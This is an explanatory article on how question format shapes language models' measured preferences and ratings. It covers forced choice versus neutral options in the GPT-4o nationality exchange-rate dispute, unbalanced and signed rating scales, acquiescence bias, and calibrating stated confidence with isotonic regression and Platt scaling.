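A weak preference can produce an exchange rate of ten. Suppose GPT-4o picks one Japanese life over one American life 60% of the time (these percentages are invented). If it also picks ten lives over one in the same country only 60% of the time, nationality matters as much as a tenfold difference in lives, and the exchange rate is 10. If it picks ten lives over one 99% of the time, the same 60% preference for the Japanese life gives an exchange rate of about 1.3. The rate depends on how much weight the model gives to the number of lives as well as on how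 it treats nationality.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the ranking came from the lack of a neutral option. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same countries in both orders, three times over. On a five-point scale, it chose the midpoint, "No preference", in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others.

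They also calculated their results differently, averaging each country's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, instead of fitting utility curves. All 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 on the five-point scale. On the four-point scale, a ranking of countries returns, but the scores don't show whether it implies trading anything like ten lives in one country for one in another.

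The published versions of *Utility Engineering* contain no direct reply to Khan and colleagues. The version Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025 still uses forced choices and doesn't cite them. It moves the exchange rates to an appendix and adds a comparison with random answers. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for a model that answers at random. This shows that the preferences across the 500 outcomes in the main test aren't pure noise. But those outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a model can rank them consistently without having preferences about nationality.

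### Two explanations

Each side's explanation runs through several steps:

| Step | Forced choice creates the preferences | The neutral option conceals them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o has no preference between nationalities | GPT-4o values some nationalities more than others |
| 2 | Told to reply "A" or "B", it has to pick one anyway | Training has taught it to say that all lives are equal |
| 3 | Slight associations with country names tip the answer, usually the same way | "No preference" fits that training, so it gives this answer whenever it can |
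| 4 | The calculation turns the tilt into an exchange rate | Without that answer, its real preference decides |
| Conclusion | The ranking says little about the model's other decisions | The ranking may affect its other decisions |

Khan and colleagues describe the answers as largely a product of how the researchers asked. Mazeika and colleagues hold that the preferences exist but that only a large set of comparisons reveals them.

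Under both explanations, GPT-4o's forced answers lean in a consistent direction, but the explanations differ on whether the lean affects anything else. A weak lean could produce both results if GPT-4o answers "No preference" whenever its lean is small. It would then be wrong to conclude from the five-point scale that the lean is zero, or from the forced choices that it is strong.

The lean might also reflect something other than the value of lives. The question was which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and the conference version of *Utility Engineering* acknowledges that each model could assume its own background facts. GPT-4o might, for example, make different assumptions about how many people in each country need saving.

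### Tests that could settle it

Swapping two options shows when a model has no preference and is just repeating the same letter. Mazeika and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o, which answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It consistently chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference, so this pattern can't explain the country ranking. Khan and colleagues also used both orders, and their four-point scale still produced unequal scores.

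Rewording the question is a less decisive test than adding or removing a neutral option. GPT-4o's preference rankings stayed much the same across seven languages and several phrasings, but stable associations with country names would produce the same result.

Another test is to tell the model to answer at random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten open models in a study of social bias. It measured skew, the percentage of answers that favour one group minus the percentage that favour the other. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose whether a man or a woman should receive some benefit, its skew was 77 points. When told to answer at random, it still had a skew of 72 points. Some other models did much better. On one set of stereotypes, Qwen3.6-35B's skew went from 57 points to 5 points in the opposite direction.

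Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret the remaining skew as hidden bias. But the skew also supports step 3 of the view that forced choice creates preferences, because a model can lean heavily one way without being asked for a preference.

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), a study of 24 models. The researchers ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each model. They based the *stated* ranking on which of two values the model said matters more, and the *revealed* ranking on its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas that set values against each other. In some versions, the model could also answer "Equal preference" or "Depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

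When the stated-preference questions included neutral options, models chose them between 48% and 100% of the time. Leaving out the neutral answers improved the match between the stated-preference rankings and the rankings from the dilemmas across models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. If neutral answers mainly concealed real preferences, leaving them out should have weakened the match. The improvement suggests that many of the forced answers about values were noise.

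However, the dilemmas still forced a choice. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers there too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave so few non-neutral answers that any ranking was unreliable, so this result doesn't show that the models had no preferences.

Evidence about behaviour outside such questions is limited. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which museum painting they would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the models' utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over to free-form answers, but the example does not involve nationality. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite weaker results from other teams. In one study, models' expressed values had correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 with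 their ratings of matching actions. In another, the correlation with behaviour in a donation task was below 0.3.

Neither side of the dispute tested whether the exchange rates predicted GPT-4o's decisions in a practical task, such as dividing a relief budget between countries. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that GPT-4o leans towards some countries when it has to choose. The tenfold exchange rate is not a reliable guide to what it would do in other situations.

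### Why the effects differ so much in size

For GPT-4o, a neutral option erased the whole ranking. Marcuzzi and colleagues, by contrast, call its effect marginal. They added "Prefer not to answer" to questions that compared two groups, and they write that this rarely moved the skew by more than 5 percentage points. Their own figures for gender show larger effects. The skew moved by at least 5 points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and question set:

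| Question | Neutral answers, median of ten models | Models whose skew moved by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is more unusual? (StereoSet) | 3% | 1 of 10 |
| Which sentence is more unusual? (RedditBias) | 18% | 4 of 10 |
| Which group is likelier to have made a toxic statement? | 25% | 3 of 10 |
| Which group should receive a benefit? | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Who fits a description, when the text doesn't say? | 98% | 9 of 10 |

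The neutral option mattered least where models seldom used it. Picking the more unusual of two sentences looks like an ordinary language task, so most models answered. Choosing who deserves a benefit is clearly sensitive, and most models nearly always declined. Comparing the value of human lives is even more sensitive, which may be why GPT-4o never took a side.

How researchers count neutral answers matters even more. When Llama 3.1 70B could decline to say which group should receive a benefit, its skew fell from 77 points to 33, but the second figure covers only the 8% of answers that named a group. If the other 92% are counted as favouring neither group, the skew is about 3 points.

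Khan and colleagues counted each neutral answer as 0.5, the middle of their scale. Marcuzzi and colleagues excluded neutral answers, as did Mahajan and colleagues. In the five-point test of GPT-4o, every answer was neutral, so excluding them would leave no data, and the two kinds of result can't contradict each other.

The better method depends on the use. If a company has a model choose between job applicants and sends every neutral answer to a person, the 3-point figure measures the bias across all the model's answers, and the 33-point figure measures it only in the decisions the model makes on its own. The second figure is less reliable when the model makes few such decisions. With 98% neutral answers, it is based on only 2 answers in 100, so some of the movement in the table's last row is probably chance.

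Neutral options also differ in meaning depending on their wording. "No preference" means that the two sides are equal, "Depends" means that the question lacks detail, and "Prefer not to answer" gives no judgment of either side. In the study by Mahajan and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal preference" in about 70% of cases. A study that offers only one of these labels may therefore get more neutral answers from one model than from another, even if both are equally undecided.

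### Options that almost nobody chooses

Adding or removing an option can change a model's other answers even if the model hardly ever picks that option. A model that behaves this way breaks a rule economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which adding or removing a third option should not change the odds between the other two. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a large preregistered test of this rule using questions with known answers. They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. Jev sorted customers' requests and news articles into categories, and the researchers compared the odds between the correct category and its strongest rival before and after they added another option.

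Adding an option from an unrelated field, such as a news topic in a list of banking requests, changed the odds between the correct answer and its rival, even though the added option received at most 0.1% of the probability. After allowing for random variation between runs, the typical change multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.2. A correct answer with 75% to its rival's 25% would move to about 79% or 71%. These figures come from cases where both categories were plausible. Accuracy over all cases barely changed, from 85.5% to between 85.3% and 86.1%, depending on the added option.

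This probably happens because the model processes all the options together. A small Qwen model that was given the whole list in its prompt was much less stable, and one added option typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three. A third system scored each option separately, and its odds hardly changed. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each category also removed the effect of added options, but Jev then picked the right category 8.7 percentage points less often.

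Removing a popular option has similar effects. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) took questions with several correct answers and removed the one the model gave the highest probability. If the remaining options had kept their proportions, the probability of the next correct answer would have risen to an average of 0.80 with Jev on one question set, but it reached only 0.67. With GPT-6 Luna Decisions on another set, it rose to 0.68 instead of the expected 0.59. An analyst therefore can't work out how a model would have answered without a neutral option by deleting the neutral answers and rescaling the others, and has to run the model again with the shorter list.

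### Questions with a correct answer

Most of this evidence concerns values and preferences, and none of these experiments adds or removes a neutral option on ordinary true-or-false claims. Rajput and colleagues added irrelevant options rather than neutral ones. Their results still suggest that adding "cannot tell" to a fact-checking prompt could change the probabilities of "true" and "false", even for claims where the model never uses that option, while leaving accuracy much the same.

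The closest experiment with a neutral option is in the last row of the bias table. Its questions give too little information to identify anyone, so the sensible response is to decline to pick a person. When the ten models had that option, they chose it between 80% and almost 100% of the time. Without it, they had to guess, and most models' guesses were skewed towards the stereotype. In a separate check, Marcuzzi and colleagues included enough information to settle the question. Models then mostly answered correctly, and it no longer made a significant difference whether they compared two people or considered each separately. A neutral option for factual verdicts will therefore probably matter most where the model has little evidence.

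With factual claims, a researcher can also settle the argument that the country comparisons leave open, by checking whether the forced answers are right. Take the earlier example of a model that gives a neutral answer to 40 of 100 claims. The researcher puts those 40 claims to it again without the neutral option. If about 20 of the new verdicts are correct, they are no better than guesses, and the neutral answers were appropriate. If 32 are correct, the neutral answers left out useful information. If only 12 are correct, the model leans towards common mistakes on these claims, and forcing a verdict would mislead the user more often than tossing a coin.

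The researcher should also give the model the other 60 claims again, since the shorter list of answers may change those verdicts too.

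## Unequal labels, signed numbers and the order of options

Changing the labels on a scale can change an AI model's ratings even if its beliefs stay the same. In the *cutpoint model*, each label covers an interval of beliefs, and the rater picks the label whose interval contains the rater's belief. New labels move the cutpoints between the intervals.

### How unequal labels shift the ratings

Suppose a seven-point scale has one label for "certainly false", one for even odds and five for different degrees of "true". The rater picks the label nearest to their belief, so each cutpoint lies halfway between two neighbouring labels. Suppose also that the rater's beliefs about a set of claims are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

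| Rating | Chance of truth it stands for | Beliefs that get this rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0–25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25–55% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 55–65% | 10% |
| 4 | 70% | 65–75% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | 75–85% | 10% |
| 6 | 90% | 85–95% | 10% |
| 7 | 100% | 95–100% | 5% |

The average rating is 3.0. An analyst who converts the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale in equal steps gets (3 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.33 and concludes that the rater finds most of the claims doubtful, although the rater's average belief is 0.5. With seven evenly spaced labels, the same beliefs would give an average rating of 4 and a converted average of 0.5.

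Averaging the percentages in the second column also gives the correct 50%, but individual ratings can still be inaccurate. A belief of 30% gets the label for 50%, because the only alternative is 0%. If the rater is perfectly calibrated, the claims rated 2 are true 40% of the time, so a calibration test would show a 10-point error caused entirely by the labels.

Unequal labels harm the ranking of the claims much less. With a perfectly calibrated rater, the AUROC for separating true claims from false ones is 0.818 on this scale and 0.825 on the evenly spaced one. The loss would be larger for a set of mostly false claims, since nearly all of them would get a 1 or a 2.

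The neutral label on this scale is at 2, and the midpoint, 4, stands for a 70% chance of truth. If an AI model answers with the middle number whenever it is unsure, those answers are counted as leaning towards "true". The cutpoint model assumes that the rater chooses a number by its label, which is false for an AI model that chooses by position.

An unbalanced scale can still be sensible. If most of the claims are probably true, extra labels on the true side allow finer distinctions where they are most useful. Dai and Wang's scale from 60 to 100 applied the same idea to numbers, but the models didn't spread out their ratings in response.

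### Unbalanced scales in fact-checking

PolitiFact rates statements as "True", "Mostly True", "Half True", "Mostly False", "False" or "Pants on Fire". "Half True" is the closest to neutral, with two labels on the true side and three on the false side. If an analyst numbers the ratings from 1 for "Pants on Fire" to 6 for "True", a politician whose statements were all rated "Half True" would average 4, or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

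The additional label on the false side also doesn't fit on a single scale from false to true. PolitiFact defines both "False" and "Pants on Fire" statements as inaccurate, but "Pants on Fire" claims are also ridiculous. A model can therefore assign full probability to a statement being wrong and still split that probability between the two labels.

PolitiFact's founding editor, Bill Adair, described an older version of the scale that had "Barely True" in place of "Mostly False". The definition was almost the same: the statement contains some truth but ignores critical facts. A person who works from the definition would probably rate statements the same way under either name. A model that gets only the labels might not, because "Barely True" puts the statement on the true side of the scale and "Mostly False" puts it on the false side.

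Lenz, the fact-checking company, has also used an unbalanced scale. In May 2026, Lenz Research gave five models 1,000 claims from its users and four labels: "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" and "False". The prompt did not define the labels, and the models had to reply with one label and no explanation. No label clearly fits a claim that is mostly false but has some basis in fact. "Misleading" is also ambiguous, since a misleading claim can be literally accurate. When at least three models chose "True", all five did so 47% of the time. The figure was 5% for "Misleading" and zero for "Mostly True".

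For the August test, Lenz Research switched to five balanced labels and defined each one. These are the average shares of verdicts across the five models in each test:

| Label | May | August |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44% | 49% |
| Mostly True | 14% | 19% |
| Misleading (May) or Mixed (August) | 12% | 6% |
| Mostly False | not offered | 10% |
| False | 30% | 16% |

The new label "Mostly False" probably doesn't explain all of the change in verdicts. It seems to explain the drop in "False", since some claims that would have been rated "False" or "Misleading" could now be rated "Mostly False". But the combined share of "True" and "Mostly True" also rose from 59% to 68%, even though those two labels kept their names. In the cutpoint model, adding a label on the false side should reduce the shares of the neighbouring labels without changing the share at the far end of the scale.

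The difference between the two tests can't be attributed to the labels, because between May and August Lenz also changed the models and the claims, asked for reasoning before the verdict, and gave all five models web search. Search alone can change many verdicts. In May, Gemini 3 Pro took part both with and without it, and the two versions gave the same verdict on only 75% of the claims. The share rated "Misleading" was 3% without search and 9% with it. Models also differed widely under the same labels. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 called 17% of claims "False", while Gemini 3 Pro without search called 40% "False".

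### What a minus sign does

The numbers printed beside the labels can also change the answers. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) describes a 1988 survey in which 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The points ran from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for the others.

| | 0 to 10 | −5 to +5 |
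|---|---|---|
| Chose the midpoint or lower | 34% | 13% |
| Chose the midpoint itself | 20% | 9% |
| Average, counting the lowest point as 0 | 6.4 | 7.3 |

According to the researchers, "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success beside a 0 but failure beside a −5, so the minus signs turned a one-sided scale into a two-sided one. Someone with an uneventful career could accept the label beside a 0 and reject it beside a −5.

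People might also dislike giving themselves a negative score. To check this, Schwarz and colleagues had students rate either themselves or their parents, and the signs made a similar difference for both. The signs also affect people who read a rating. In a third experiment, 22 students read how another person had rated their satisfaction with their own health, and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 2.2 visits when the rating was −4 on the signed scale and 1.0 when it was the equivalent 1 on the unsigned scale.

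*Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales* (Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad, 2007) found a similar effect on seven-point scales. Numbering the points from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end.

Language models show the effect too. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Their 16 scales combined whole numbers or decimals, ranges of 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and signed or unsigned numbers. They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal categories, such as negative, neutral and positive. Then they compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

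| What changed | Average change in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding accounts for some of this. On a three-point scale, whole numbers allow only scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion. If the underlying scores were evenly spread, rounding alone would move them by 0.125 on average, close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues measured when they switched between decimals and whole numbers. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move the scores by only about 0.013, but the measured change was 0.078. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the rest, since the open models' answers were partly random. Changing the sign involves no rounding, because both scales have the same number of points.

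The effect of the sign was largest for toxicity, the only one-sided quality in the study. With decimals allowed, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the highest category on signed scales and 12% to 22% on unsigned ones. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt defined the lowest number that way.

This could happen if a model takes 0 as harmless on a scale from −5 to +5. Suppose it places a comment 40% of the way from harmless to extremely toxic. On a scale from 0 to 10 it answers 4, which converts to 0.4 and falls in the middle category. On the signed scale it answers 2, which converts to 0.7 and falls in the highest category. Any comment more than a third of the way to extreme toxicity would fall in the highest category on the signed scale, while the threshold on the unsigned scale is two thirds.

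We can't tell from the human labels which scale gave better answers, because they record the share of people who found a comment toxic rather than how toxic it was. Under these labels, 43% of comments fall in the highest category, which is closer to the results from the signed scales.

Two likely remedies made little difference. A detailed marking guide changed the average sensitivity to each feature of the scale by less than 0.01. Raising the three open models' reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest reduced the share of texts that changed category with the sign by 2.6 percentage points.

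Jo and colleagues recommend unsigned numbers for one-sided qualities. By that logic, −3 to +3 would suit a scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", where the negative numbers have an obvious meaning. The same range would be a poor choice for a certainty scale, because a model might take 0 as "no certainty" and leave the lower half unused. But nobody in these studies tested signed numbers on confidence ratings. Toxicity was also the only one-sided quality in the experiment, so something else about it could explain its larger effect.

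### Turning the scale round

Reversing a scale shows whether a model responds to the labels or to the positions of the numbers. If a model rates a claim 6 when 7 means "certainly true", it should rate the claim 2 when 7 means "certainly false". A model that gives 6 both times isn't using the labels.

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six small open models a Norwegian questionnaire about moral values, with its six-point scale in normal and reversed order. The questionnaire includes two control questions that catch people who aren't paying attention. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing both controls on the normal scale and a 30% chance on the reversed one.

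Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-14B passed in both directions, but their other answers still changed with the direction of the scale. When the researchers reversed it, the measured distance between each model's moral profile and the Norwegian average roughly halved, falling from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma. A study that used only one direction could therefore have made either model look much more or much less like Norwegians. Andersen and Dichas report the average of the two directions and say they don't know which is closer to the model's real profile.

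*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) also averages over directions. It tested the moral views of 15 models, all now outdated, by adapting a questionnaire written for humans. The original questionnaire uses a seven-point agreement scale but explains only three of the points: 1 (strongly disagree), 4 (neither) and 7 (strongly agree). With those instructions, the models' answers varied significantly with the wording of the prompt. Marraffini and colleagues therefore listed all seven options, as numbers in some versions of the prompt and as verbal labels in others. They also reversed the options in some versions and averaged the answers over six versions in total. Because they made these changes together, their results don't show how much each one helped.

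Averaging can hide a fixed answer, as with GPT-4o's answer of "A" in both orders. A model that always answers 7 gets scores of 7 and, after conversion, 1. These average to 4, the same as a neutral model's scores, but are more spread out. Falcon-40B's average of 4.27 on one set of statements was close to neutral, yet its answers had a standard deviation of 2.57 to 2.76 on the benchmark's two sets, where the largest possible value is about 3. Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers were this inconsistent.

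### Do models lean towards "yes" or "no"?

People tend to agree with statements whatever the content, which survey researchers call *acquiescence bias*. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that it changes answers by about 10%. To look for it in models, Braun took classification questions about legal texts and worded each in several ways. In a neutral version, the model had to choose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". In others, Braun asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

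Braun concludes that in English, models lean towards the word "no", even when "no" signals agreement. The published counts point to a different conclusion. All three columns below show the share of answers that amount to choosing the second option, "void" in the example, out of 3,394 English questions:

| Model | Chose "void" over "valid" | "No" to "Is it valid?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" |
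|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

The second and third columns are both higher than the first for every model, whereas a lean towards the word "no" would have raised the second and lowered the third. Braun concluded that there was such a lean after comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question with "void" answers to the neutral one. But "no, I don't disagree" means "valid", so those answers should be compared with the "valid" answers to the neutral question, and "no" was less common than "valid" for all five models.

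The models may tend to reject whatever description the question proposes, which would still be the opposite of the human tendency. An order effect could also explain the counts. The neutral question always named "valid" first, so if the models favoured the first option, they chose "valid" too often there and only appeared to become more negative when the wording changed. Asking the neutral question in both orders would separate these explanations. Braun found no clear pattern in German and Polish, and all the texts were legal.

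It is safest to assume that a model's true-or-false judgment can change depending on whether the prompt is "Is this claim true?" or "Is this claim true or false?" In Braun's test, GPT-4o's share of negative answers differed by 26 percentage points between the equivalent wordings.

### Separating the belief from the lean

Pairs of opposite questions make it possible to measure how far a model leans towards one end of a scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models and personality questionnaires that mix statements such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent who favours high numbers will agree with both. For answers to two opposite statements, the method gives:

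lean = (first answer + second answer) ÷ 2 − midpoint

position = midpoint + (first answer − second answer) ÷ 2

The same arithmetic works for claims. Suppose a model rates "Rome lies further north than New York City" 6 out of 7 for truth and rates the negation 4. The lean is 1 point towards "true", and the position is 5, a mild belief that Rome lies further north. In Imel and Qi's result, the probabilities of a claim and its negation summed to 1.18 instead of 1, which is an average lean of 9 percentage points towards "true".

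Across people, answers to the two kinds of statement moved in opposite directions. For the anxiety questions, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with the other. Meyer and colleagues turn this correlation into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from leaning:

share = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

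Across five personality traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five models gave the same number to every statement, but leaving them out didn't change the overall pattern.

Leaning explains 81% to 90% of the differences *between* models, not of any one answer. Even small leans would explain most of those differences if all the models had nearly the same personality, but the leans weren't small. Over a wider set of tests, their average size was about five times the average person's for open models and about two and a half times for commercial ones. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so a single correction for "yes-saying" would make some of them worse.

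A lean can also make a poor questionnaire look reliable. When all the statements point the same way, a model that tends to pick high numbers answers them all similarly, which looks like a consistent trait. Across 29 tests, the models' answers were less consistent when the statements were more balanced (correlation −0.95). The relationship remained strong when the researchers reversed the answer scale for a whole test, because a lean still pushes every answer the same way. They suggest reversing the scale for only half the questions, but say this is untested.

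Personality questions have no correct answers, and a model has far better evidence about Rome's latitude than about whether it stays calm. Leans may therefore matter less for factual claims, especially ones the model knows well, but the personality experiments don't show how much less.

### Testing label balance on its own

None of these experiments changes only the balance of the labels shown to a language model. Lenz changed the labels along with almost everything else, Jo and colleagues changed the numbers and the format, and the reversal studies kept the same labels but reversed their order. Even with people, studies comparing balanced and unbalanced scales have had mixed results.

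In a simple experiment, a researcher could give one model the same claims twice, once with Lenz's four labels from May and once with its five from August, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Defining the labels in both versions would separate the effect of balance from the effect of definitions. A repeat run with unchanged labels would show how many verdicts change by chance.

The cutpoint model predicts that claims the AI rates "True" on one scale will stay "True" on the other, and that the new "Mostly False" label will be applied to claims previously rated "Misleading" or "False". If many "True" verdicts also change, and more do so than in the repeat run, the AI isn't just fitting fixed beliefs to new intervals, and adjusting the cutpoints won't be enough to compare ratings from the two scales.

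## Turning ratings into usable probabilities

Methods for correcting a model's ratings differ mainly in what they require. The simplest needs only a sample of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Others need the model's token probabilities, its activations or the ability to retrain it. If the model's ratings lean towards one end of the scale, averaging them over a normal and a reversed scale before correcting them can remove some of the bias.

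### With marked answers

Suppose a model answers 100 exam questions and rates its certainty in each answer 5, 6 or 7 out of 7. A teacher marks the answers and finds that 80 are right.

| Rating | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy | Pulled towards the average | Forced into order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 85% | 71% |
| 6 | 40 | 26 | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| 7 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 88% | 88% |

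The first step is to replace each rating with its observed accuracy, so a 7 becomes 90%. This requires no assumptions about what the ratings were meant to mean or how far apart they are. But only ten answers were rated 5, so the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 60% to 98%.

The second step pulls each group towards the overall accuracy of 80%, as if it contained ten more answers of which eight were right:

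adjusted accuracy = (correct + 10 × 0.8) ÷ (answers + 10)

This moves the small group by 5 points and the largest by less than 2. The number ten is a judgment call. A larger number would move the groups more, and an analyst can compare several values on marked answers set aside for this.

A rating of 5 still stands for higher accuracy than a 6. *Isotonic regression* removes such reversals by merging neighbouring ratings that are out of order and giving them their weighted average, here (10 × 85 + 40 × 68) ÷ 50 = 71.4%. It repeats this until the values never fall as the rating rises. Merging makes sense if the reversal is due to chance, as it may well be with only ten answers rated 5. If the reversal persisted in a large sample, merging would discard real information. For example, the 1s that Gemini gave in the Lenz test may have meant full certainty, but merging would average them with the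 other low ratings.

*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve instead. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for stated confidence c:

log-odds of corrected confidence = a × log-odds of c + b

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a stated 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81% (odds of about 4.4 to 1), and 80% becomes 67%. Fitting two numbers takes less data than fitting every rating separately, but the curve can't follow an irregular pattern. The method also needs percentages as input, and the analyst has to lower a stated 100% slightly first because its odds are infinite. Isotonic regression needs only the order of the ratings, so it suits a 1-to-7 scale with no percentages attached.

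Corrections of this kind can greatly reduce large errors. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers three models and seven question sets, isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.322 to 0.038 in one case. The correction could add noise when the error was already tiny, and in another case ECE rose from 0.005 to 0.026.

Neither method can make the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two ratings, and Platt scaling kept the order in all 22 combinations of model and task in the small-model study. If the ratings carry no information, as when a model rates every answer 95, isotonic regression changes them all to roughly the average accuracy. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes software that guesses where the users in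 a text collection live and scores its confidence in each guess. For guesses about a user's US state, the corrected scores all came out close to the average accuracy. The guesses were right about 77% of the time for users who mentioned places explicitly and 52% for the rest, whatever the score.

Ratings can also be calibrated to expert scores instead of probabilities. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression on 330 scores from expert panels to align LLM judges' scores with the experts'. The judges had been too strict, so the correction raised every score. Because the maximum was still 5, this compressed the scores into a narrower range.

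### When the questions or the model change

The table of corrected values depends on how hard the questions were. In the example, the model gave a 7 to 45 of its 80 right answers (56%) and 5 of its 20 wrong ones (25%). If it gives 7s at the same rates on a harder exam, where it gets only 40 of 100 questions right, it will give a 7 to about 22.5 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Answers rated 7 will then be right 60% of the time, but the old table will still convert a 7 to 88%.

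Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted isotonic regression on one combination of model and mathematics problem set and applied it unchanged to another. The problem sets included GSM8K, which contains school-level problems, and GSMHard, a harder counterpart. They used the average token probability of the final answer rather than a stated rating, but the corrections work the same way.

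| Correction fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the correction did far more harm than the original overconfidence. Llama gets 82% of these problems right, so overconfidence could account for an error of at most 0.18. An error of 0.62 means the corrected confidence was much too low. Qwen's token probabilities are nearly all close to 1, so the correction probably assigned low confidence to anything slightly lower, although such values are normal for Llama.

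Ma and colleagues found that a new correction based on only 50 marked answers often brought a substantial improvement. They needed more answers for the easier question sets, where a random sample contains few errors. It is safest to mark a fresh sample whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of question changes.

### With token probabilities

When the probabilities of the rating digits are available, a rating can be computed from all of them instead of only the most likely digit. The two claims in the earlier table of invented probabilities both got a 6 under greedy decoding. Multiplying each digit by its probability and adding the results gives 5.96 for claim A and 4.53 for claim B.

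The judgment-distribution study by Wang and colleagues, introduced earlier, compared this mean with the most likely digit across four LLM judges and several ways of asking. In 92 of 120 comparisons, judges picked the better of two texts more often when the mean was used. The study also tested whether the judge should explain briefly before scoring. The table shows how often each judge picked the better text on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs, when it scored each text separately from 1 to 9.

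| Judge | Likeliest digit, with explanation | Likeliest digit, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for the mean and 1.4 for the likeliest digit. This fits the earlier finding that explanations narrow the score probabilities, which leaves the mean with little advantage over the likeliest digit. But when the judges had to name the better of two texts directly, the three smaller ones mostly did better with an explanation. Podolak and Verma also found that long reasoning made a model's stated confidence more informative, so both versions are worth testing on the task at hand.

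Using a finer scale does not remove the need to take the mean of the model's score distribution. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, using the most likely score produced more ties, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%.

These figures concern the ranking of texts, and a mean of 4.53 is not a probability. Averaging also treats the steps between digits as equal. To get probabilities, an analyst can treat the mean as a finer rating and apply isotonic regression to it.

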